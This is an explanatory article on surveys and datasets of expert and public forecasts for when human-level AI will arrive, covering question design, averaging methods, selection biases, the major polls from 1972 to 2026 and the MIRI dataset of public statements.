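# Surveys and datasets of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive

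## What a timeline prediction says and how predictions are collected

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines concern human-level AI, which loosely means machines that match people across most or all tasks. Since 1972 researchers have gathered such forecasts from AI scientists, philosophers, professional forecasters and members of the public. A few have also searched books, talks and interviews for dates that experts volunteered. The answers range from "it already exists" to "never", partly because people disagree about the technology, but also in good part because they were answering different questions.

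In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. For a second question, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two questions seem to describe the same event. The researchers do not fully know why, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

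### What a prediction has to contain

A usable prediction includes an event, a date or range of dates, and a probability, along with the day it was made and some information about who made it. "AI within 30 years" is ambiguous without these details. The year it refers to depends on when someone said it, such as 2002 for a prediction from 1972 or 2056 for one made today. "AI" might mean a machine that passes for human in conversation, one that could do any office job, or one that has in fact replaced most workers. Without a probability, readers can't tell whether the speaker is nearly certain, thinks the odds are even, or is only refusing to rule it out. "Within" also leaves unclear whether 30 years is a best guess or an outer limit.

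The AI Impacts result, stated in full, is specific enough to dispute and eventually check. In December 2024, researchers who publish at leading AI venues gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that by 2042 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The event is the part of a timeline prediction that needs the most care. AI Impacts calls its task-based event high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its job-based event is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for both events, respondents were told to ignore work that depends on the worker being human, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A robot surgeon that beat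 human surgeons at lower cost would count even if no hospital bought one.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, use "HLMI" for something weaker. They polled experts in 2012 and 2013 about an HLMI that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. This is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a forecaster could predict a much earlier date for it without contradiction.

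AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. It has no agreed test, so surveys can get very different answers about it without contradicting each other. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), set a much harder test. Its AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no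 more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert's date for that was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

A prediction has to specify a stage of arrival as well as an ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in everyday products and when it has measurable effects on society. These stages can be decades apart. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the same lag may not apply to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect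 on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Predictions can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put similar questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff may well know more about the technology, but they have also chosen to work on it, so we can't tell from these percentages how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

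The relevant date for a prediction is the day people answered the survey. AI Impacts published its December 2024 results in September 2026, as Portfolio notes, so the newest figures in the series were already 21 months old when they were published.

### From answers to a curve

A person who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 must also have some view about its chances by 2035 and by 2080. The probabilities they give to each possible arrival year, plus any probability that it never arrives, make up a probability distribution. Adding these probabilities year by year gives a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that HLMI has arrived by any given year. The curve can rise or stay flat, but it cannot fall. The 50% year is the year when the curve reaches 50%.

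Müller and Bostrom's poll gives three points on such a curve. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports the median answers as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The probability rises 40 percentage points in the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 and another 40 in the next 35 years, so the curve climbs about twice as fast in the first period as in the second. The remaining 10% lies beyond 2075.

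Müller and Bostrom asked a fixed-probabilities question, in which respondents see a set of probabilities and give the year by which they think the event is that likely to have happened. In a fixed-years question, respondents see a set of years, or intervals such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and estimate the probability that the event will happen by each. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents one type of question and half the other. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves to get the aggregate forecast.

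Researchers can average survey answers by taking the median or the mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose three researchers put their 50% years at 2032, 2045 and 2400. The median, which is the middle answer when the three are put in order, is 2045. The mean, which is the sum divided by three, is 2159, more than a century from any of their answers. If the most sceptical researcher says 24000 instead of 2400, the median doesn't change but the mean rises to 9359. The same thing happens with real answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to one version of the FAOL question was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, according to the raw figures tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

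AI Impacts instead takes the mean of the probabilities for each year, which limits how far one extreme forecast can move the result. If the three researchers give chances of 90%, 50% and 1% for 2045, the mean is 47%. Even if the sceptic lowered the 1% to zero, the mean would still be about 47%.

A 50% year alone also doesn't show the shape of the probability curve. The 2023 aggregate for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. "Researchers expect HLMI in 2047" is a poor summary because the aggregate gives a one-in-five chance that HLMI won't have arrived by 2110. For this reason, Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve.

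Conditions are also easy to overlook. AI Impacts asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents had to set aside risks such as a world war. The LEAP date of 2050 is the year by which the median expert saw a 50% chance of AGI, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Someone who held both median views would therefore give 2050 a chance of 40% (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until some years later.

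### Three ways of collecting

Researchers can collect predictions by compiling published ones, inviting a defined population to answer a survey, or returning repeatedly to a standing panel or an open forecasting platform. All of these methods face selection effects, which distort the results when the people or statements included differ from those left out.

People who compile public statements decide how to search for them and how to turn each remark into a date, which takes some judgement when the remark is vague. The speaker chose the event to predict, the wording and the occasion, and often gave no probability. But the method can show what people thought in years when nobody ran a survey, and sometimes why.

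Public statements probably overrepresent early predictions, because people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in three centuries. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* gives this sort of reason for expecting publication to favor early dates. It also reports that survey predictions run a bit later overall than public statements. This is consistent with such a bias, but other differences between the two kinds of source could also explain it.

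In a survey of a defined population, respondents do not choose the topic. AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from its chosen venues, asks them standard questions, and randomly assigns different versions of a question to measure how much the wording affects the answers. For the 2024 round, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If people who reply hold different opinions from those who do not, the results have non-response bias. Müller and Bostrom's poll probably has this bias, because the AGI researchers they invited, who might be expected to favor early dates, were the most likely to complete it.

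Survey organisers can reduce non-response bias. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the team paid respondents and sent many reminders. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so skipped questions were a minor problem. The larger unknown is the people who never started the survey, so the team compared the groups it could identify. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Their underrepresentation probably makes the survey's date a little too late, whereas critics of such surveys tend to suspect that non-response makes the date too early.

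Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the results would still depend on who was invited. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that those at HLAI, a meeting on human-level AI, gave earlier dates than those at two general AI conferences. AI Impacts finds people to survey through papers published at six venues. The leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented. Any survey of AI researchers also has a selection effect, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

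A standing panel lets organisers tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. For example, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) answered both the first LEAP wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare each person's estimates of AI's impact across the two waves. A survey that draws a fresh sample each time cannot do this. The drawbacks of a panel are that the organisers choose its initial members and that members drop out.

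Anyone can post a forecast on an open website such as Metaculus and revise it later, so the platform doesn't control who takes part. Its forecasts change within days in response to news that an annual survey would miss, and it has a good record on short-term questions. Its questions must also define the event precisely enough for someone to judge whether it has happened. Sarma and colleagues argue that this makes the event narrower and easier to achieve, which probably makes platform dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

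### Calendar year and years ahead

Müller and Bostrom's respondents, answering in 2012 and 2013, had a 50% year of 2040. The LEAP experts of 2026 said 2050. By the calendar, expectations have slipped by ten years. Counted from the day of asking, though, the event was 27 or 28 years ahead for the earlier group and 24 for the later one, so it has come slightly closer. (The tests differ too, and the LEAP test is the harder one, so neither comparison is clean.)

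The AI Impacts surveys allow a better comparison because the question stayed the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 aggregate forecast put HLMI 45 years away, which meant 2061. By the end of 2024, the forecast put it 18 years away, in 2042. Of that 27-year reduction in the wait, 8 years come from the time between the two surveys and 19 from a change of opinion. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, so the wait shortened by about seven years almost entirely because six years had passed.

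The distance can also stay the same while the date moves. If experts in every decade say "20 years", the predicted date moves one year later each year. Sarma and colleagues describe this pattern, with forecasters placing AGI some 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the finding rests on a limited set of predictions. Such forecasts look steady when reported as distances but increasingly pessimistic when reported as dates.

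The target date in a fixed-years question depends on when someone answers it. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in a 2016 survey and by 2043 in a 2023 survey, so a higher percentage in the later survey doesn't necessarily mean that respondents expected human-level AI sooner. To compare the two surveys, an analyst has to fit curves to both sets of answers and read off the probability for the same calendar year.

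## Polls of conference audiences, philosophers and leading AI scientists

### Polling whoever is in the room

Measured in years ahead, the earliest known poll on human-level AI is also one of the most cautious. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, published the answers in *Nature* the next year. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50, and 25 chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom reprint these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.)

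The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years, which meant 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is longer than the medians in nearly all later surveys, which were mostly thirty to forty years. This is evidence against the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic, at least by the 1970s. But the options were far apart, so someone who expected 35 years had to pick 20 or 50, and Grace suspects that some people rounded up. Michie also wrote almost nothing about the method, so we don't know how the 67 respondents came to take part or how many others declined.

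The next poll on record came more than thirty years later, in 2005, when William Bainbridge reported on 26 contributors to the *Converging Technologies* reports, which covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They gave dates for a long list of possible inventions. Their median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of the contributors worked in AI. Many seem to have come from government bodies and national laboratories. Their date could be late because they had less reason than AI researchers to be enthusiastic about AI, or because they knew less about it.

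A year later, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. Audience members voted on the earliest that machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and the remaining 23 (19%) chose an option within 50 years.

It's hard to know whose opinion this was, because the vote totals don't separate the founders of the field from students. Müller, who attended, recalls many prominent researchers, including every living participant in the original 1956 workshop, and a group of graduate students. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

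The wording probably mattered. On the same day, 110 members of the audience voted on when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. This time 46% chose a date within 50 years and only 14% chose "never". The dates should be somewhat earlier, because we have to understand how to build something before we build it. But someone who thinks we will gain this understanding and still never build the machine must see some further obstacle, and consciousness is a plausible one.

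The polls that followed drew on people much keener on the idea. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and received 888 answers. About half gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind. This is by far the largest of the early polls but probably the least informative, because nobody can say what population the respondents represent.

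For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) polled 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. Seventeen were actively doing AI research, and the group included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones, including passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The median respondent put a 10% chance on this by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

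In the AGI-09 poll, the 50% year was 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil and 2045 for Nobel-quality science, so its "date for human-level AI" depends on the milestone chosen. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a table of 20 such polls, uses the date for passing the Turing test. Some respondents thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than passing the test, which requires it to fake human boredom and irrationality and hide whatever it does better than people. Others disagreed about what the test involved. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* explains that when people asked, the organisers told them to imagine an hour of conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

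The respondents also considered how funding of $100 billion a year for AGI research would affect their predictions, and they changed their dates by only a few years. (A typo on some forms gave the figure as $1 billion.) Several thought that so much money would slow progress by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues take this as a sign of sincerity, because the respondents would have received the money. That's a fair inference, but respondents who are sincere about funding may still be too optimistic about their own field.

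Two years later, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed a survey to the people who had registered for AGI-11, a later conference in the same series. Sixty of more than 200 replied, and AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030. Respondents could define AGI however they liked, so people who gave the same answer may have meant quite different machines.

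The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, polled the audience at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defines human-level AI more strictly than most surveys, as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The survey collected 35 forms, about 41% of the possible total. The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

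Those medians exclude two people who thought such a machine impossible and three who gave it a final probability between 50% and 90%, and so had no 90% year to report. Among the rest, the middle half of the answers for the 50% year ran from 2040 to 2080. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this was an informal poll of "an already self-selected group", and that some people had come in groups whose members probably thought alike.

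The audience at the Oxford conference on the impact of machine intelligence was a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. Of those who attended, 41% filled in the form, but the bigger selection happened earlier, when people decided whether to attend. Someone who thought human-level AI was three centuries away would probably not have come, and a higher response rate from the audience would not have corrected for that.

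Polls of such audiences also tend to agree with each other, but this is much weaker evidence than agreement between polls of separate communities would be. When Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, compared the polls that asked for probabilities, almost all gave a year between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Grace thought this was mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. The audiences also overlapped. Müller and Bostrom mention that many people at the 2011 Oxford conference had also been at AGI-09.

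From about 2012 the economist Robin Hanson took a different approach, informally asking some ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. About half of the answers fell between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. An advantage of this method is that the experts were reporting on progress they had seen themselves. But the calculation assumes that progress is steady and that people can judge what fraction of an unknown distance they have covered. In 2016 AI Impacts asked a much larger group similar questions and, in an initial look at the answers, did not find such long waits.

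### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted to improve on these small polls by putting the same questions to several kinds of expert. They used their own term, HLMI, for a machine that matches a typical human in most professions. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp, and "human-level" because they thought some people would resist it.

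They later wished that they had explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could drive, sell and handle office work might cover a majority of workers but not hundreds of specialised professions. One expert wrote back objecting to the words "typical human", but eventually agreed to answer.

The questionnaire started with a list of research approaches, so that respondents would think about how HLMI might come about before they gave a date for it. In the main question, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continues without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

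Müller and Bostrom sent this to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, often critical of big claims about AI.
- AGI: people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence.
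- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

The years in the table are each group's median answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
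|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In three of the four groups, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI is 2048 or 2050, yet the pooled median is 2040. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies (42%), while the most cited scientists gave 29 (17%). People also tend to pick round years, so a large block of AGI conference answers at 2040 probably kept the pooled median there, even though the other groups tended to give later years. Weighting the groups equally by averaging their medians gives 2047.

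Neither figure is the right one, because the four groups together aren't a sample of any particular population. If every group had replied at the AGI group's rate of 65%, the Greek association, as the largest, would have supplied about 160 of some 355 answers and the AGI conferences only a fifth, so the pooled year would probably have moved toward 2050. But there is no good reason to give Greek researchers that much weight either. Anyone quoting this poll does better to name a group. The paper's abstract at least gives a range, "around 2040–2050", instead of the single year that people usually repeat.

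The results also depend on the choice of average. The most cited authors' median estimate for HLMI was ten years later than the AGI group's, but the two groups' means were only a year apart, at 2072 and 2073. The pooled mean for all groups was 2081.

All of these averages leave out the people who ticked "never". Only 7 did so for the 50% year, but 28 did for the 90% year, about one respondent in six. Counting "never" as later than any date on the form would push the 90% year beyond 2075. In the opening question about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Since only 7 ticked "never" for the 50% year, many of the 30 must have left the year blank or given a date for something they had just called unreachable.

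It is harder to establish who did not respond. PT-AI and AGI participants had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, so they knew who was asking, while most people in the other two groups probably didn't. Recipients were also told in the letter that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He thought that even discussing imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's record of failure.

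To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the group of most cited authors, urging them to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the PT-AI participant expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents were more sceptical, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small for confidence. The other 25 still did not reply, and people who think the whole subject is confused would be especially likely to ignore a second email.

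### Challenges from AI scientists

The poll became controversial after Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, traced much of the alarm in the press to Bostrom and set out to ask people "who should really know". In March 2016 he wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title that honors leading researchers. This sample was not drawn from AGI conferences. Eighty Fellows replied (41%), including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks.

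Etzioni asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", where superintelligence meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the four possible answers: nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Although 92.5% of the Fellows did not expect superintelligence for at least 25 years, the answer that most Fellows chose, "more than 25 years", fits Müller and Bostrom's figures. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 50% chance that, by 2050, a machine would at least match a typical human in most professions. Someone with that view would also have ticked "more than 25 years" when asked about a machine that far outdoes the best humans. So would someone who accepted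 the pooled year of 2040, because the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years.

The question also didn't let respondents give probabilities. A Fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance, although that difference is most of what people argue about. The 25% who said "never" are more of a problem for Bostrom. In the earlier poll, only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and 16.5% did for a 90% chance. Superintelligence is a much higher bar, so some of that gap is to be expected.

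Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that he had missed why *Superintelligence* was influential, which had to do with its explanations rather than its survey data. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, they also criticised the design and interpretation of Etzioni's survey, compared the two polls in detail and found the results similar. Etzioni responded constructively and apologised, and the editors printed his response below the article.

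Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, made a stronger challenge by keeping Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and their three probabilities and changing the people. Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while the largest group consisted of people who might be expected to predict an early arrival. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh surveyed authors from two major AI conferences in January and February 2017, along with robotics experts and readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. The median answers were:

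| Group | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI experts' 50% year is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled figure. An earlier date would have been less surprising, because deep learning had advanced a great deal between the two polls. Walsh noticed that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, though polled as experts, answered most like the website's readers, at least for the 10% and 50% years.

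The AGI participants may explain only part of the gap. Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, the group that Walsh took most seriously, had a 50% year of 2050. Using that group's figure instead of the pooled one accounts for only 10 of the 21 years. Conference authors may be more cautious than the most cited scientists, or the 29 scientists who replied to Müller and Bostrom may have been the less sceptical ones. Walsh reports no response rate, so his sample could have the same weakness, and it is impossible to tell which sample is more affected.

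The questionnaires also differed. Before giving a date for HLMI, Walsh's respondents classified 70 occupations by whether automation was likely to threaten them in the next two decades. This may have reminded them how much a machine would have to master. On average, the AI experts thought 31 of the occupations were at risk and the readers 36.5. Across the groups, people who saw fewer jobs at risk also gave later dates for HLMI. Walsh's respondents also chose from a short list of years that ended with "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. Because "after 2100" had no end date, the experts' 90% years of 2109 and 2118 are best read as "some time after 2100".

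The readers don't represent the public well. They found the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, which invited them to help judge which jobs machines might take. Of the site's readers, 85% have a university degree and more than a third live in Australia. Walsh's conclusion that the public expects AI decades sooner than experts do rests on answers from people who were already reading about AI and chose to respond.

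Still, the survey seriously weakens Müller and Bostrom's claim that experts think AI will very likely reach human ability by 2075. Walsh's much larger group of AI experts did not expect a 90% chance of HLMI until the next century. The survey does less to weaken Müller and Bostrom's practical conclusion that someone should study the consequences of superintelligence before it arrives. Even these more cautious experts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2035, which in 2017 was only 18 years away. AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers produced the same 50% year as Walsh's experts, 2061, although for its own, harder version of HLMI.

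### How few philosophers took part

Few respondents to these polls were philosophers. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 107 of the 170 respondents gave computer science as their main discipline and 20 gave philosophy. Six of the 35 people at the Winter Intelligence conference worked mainly in philosophy. Michie's respondents were all computer scientists, the academics in the AGI-09 poll all worked in AI or related fields, and Etzioni and Walsh deliberately polled AI and robotics experts. In total, 26 philosophers can be identified across these polls, though some may have answered twice.

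The published results don't give separate dates for philosophers, because Müller and Bostrom break down the years by group and not by discipline. The nearest thing to a philosophers' forecast comes from the Thessaloniki group, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2048. But at least 23 of that group's 43 respondents must have come from other disciplines, since the whole poll had only 20 philosophers. The results therefore don't show that philosophers expect human-level AI by 2048.

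This may not matter much for predicting when engineers will build human-level AI, since philosophers have no obvious advantage there. It matters more for defining what human-level AI is. Dreyfus objected to the questionnaire's premises, and a form that offers only years and a box marked "never" gives respondents no way to reject them.

### Dates for subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about when, if ever, AI systems will have subjective experience. The paper defines this as having a first-person point of view on the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The question matters to philosophers too, and one of the co-authors is David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of consciousness.

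The researchers had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received invitations, 6.2% ended up in the sample. That rate is low, but invitees were offered the equivalent of $50 and told only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to sign up. Members of the public came from an online survey platform, which matched them to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

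Some respondents answered a fixed-years question and others a fixed-probabilities question. The medians were:

| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| 10% year | 2030 | 2030 |
| 50% year | 2050 | 2050 |
| 90% year | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never exists | 10% | 25% |

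The two question formats gave inconsistent answers. Researchers asked for the year by which AI experience was 90% likely said 2100, while those asked for its probability by 2100 said 70%. The public's answers differed more, with 90% by 2075 in the first format and 60% by 2100 in the second. Dreksler and colleagues suggest this is because people asked for a year could not answer "never", so even someone who gave AI experience a 40% chance of ever existing had to name a year by which it would be 50% likely. The probability answers, which imply later dates and less certainty, are probably closer to what people believed.

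The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Half of the researchers put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 1% or less, but the mean was 12%, so a minority must have thought it quite likely. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 10%, and their mean was 29%. Members of both groups typically rated their confidence in their forecasts at about 50%, or "somewhat confident".

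The researchers' 50% year for AI with subjective experience, 2050, is also the year that the most cited authors gave Müller and Bostrom for HLMI, but the two forecasts are about different things. HLMI is about what a machine can do, and subjective experience is about whether it feels anything. A machine could do every job in the economy and feel nothing, and one with only the abilities of a mouse might feel pain. The AI researchers seem to have distinguished ability from experience, since most did not think that any of the tasks they were shown required subjective experience for human-level performance. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to match a human therapist, judge or author of complex books, so for many of them a forecast about ability is partly a forecast about experience.

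People will notice if machines start to carry out most professions, but an AI system could have subjective experience without people agreeing that it does. Both groups put the chance that we would be able to tell at only 60%. Dreksler and colleagues think the forecasts are more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology.

They also recommend surveying philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and other consciousness researchers, because technical AI researchers may not know the theories these experts use. Some of this work has begun. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts on digital minds (computer systems that could have experiences) in 2025, and David Bourget and Chalmers reported philosophers' views in 2023. Dreksler and colleagues say both are broadly in line with their own main finding that AI probably has no experiences now but may have them in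 the future.

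## The MIRI dataset of public statements

Michie's is the only poll on record from before 2005, so most of the evidence about what people expected before then consists of dates they gave in books, articles and talks. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect such statements, and the collection went online in August 2012. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so researchers call the collection the MIRI dataset. It is the best-known evidence for the idea that human-level AI always seems to be about 20 years away.

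### Gathering and sorting the statements

Wang and Potter searched the literature available online and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the search exhaustive in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. But Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the first write-up of the results, describes the list as "necessarily incomplete".

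The sources included journal articles, books, interviews, a feature in *Life* magazine and the combined results of some surveys. Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, sorted the predictions into categories. He and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, counted all claims about future AI that could turn out to be false as predictions, including an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies.

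Armstrong could find a date for human-level AI in only 95 of the 257 statements. The rest included research plans, claims that AI is impossible, and conditional forecasts, for example that AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.

Limiting the list to statements with dates leaves out sceptics who said that AI was impossible. Armstrong noticed that doubters often said this in the early days of computing, while more recent doubters tend to say that AI will take a century or two. No dated prediction in the collection from before the 1990s was for more than 50 years ahead. The dated statements alone therefore make the early decades seem more hopeful than they were.

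*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) labels 62 of the 95 dated predictions as expert and the other 33 as non-expert, but these labels later turned out to be wrong. The paper defines experts as people with a background in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development. Non-experts include journalists and amateurs.

### Armstrong's single date

Very few of the 95 statements gave a year and a probability. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate for human-level AI. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, lists the rules he followed:

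- If the statement gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If it reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If it gave a date only for something less or more than human-level AI, such as a child-like machine or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong did not adjust the dates in the last group because the collection had few predictions of lesser AI and roughly as many of greater AI. The errors may therefore cancel out in an average, though they remain in the individual entries.

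The term "median" is loose here, because the dataset records "by 2030" as 2030 whether the speaker thought the odds were even or was nearly certain.

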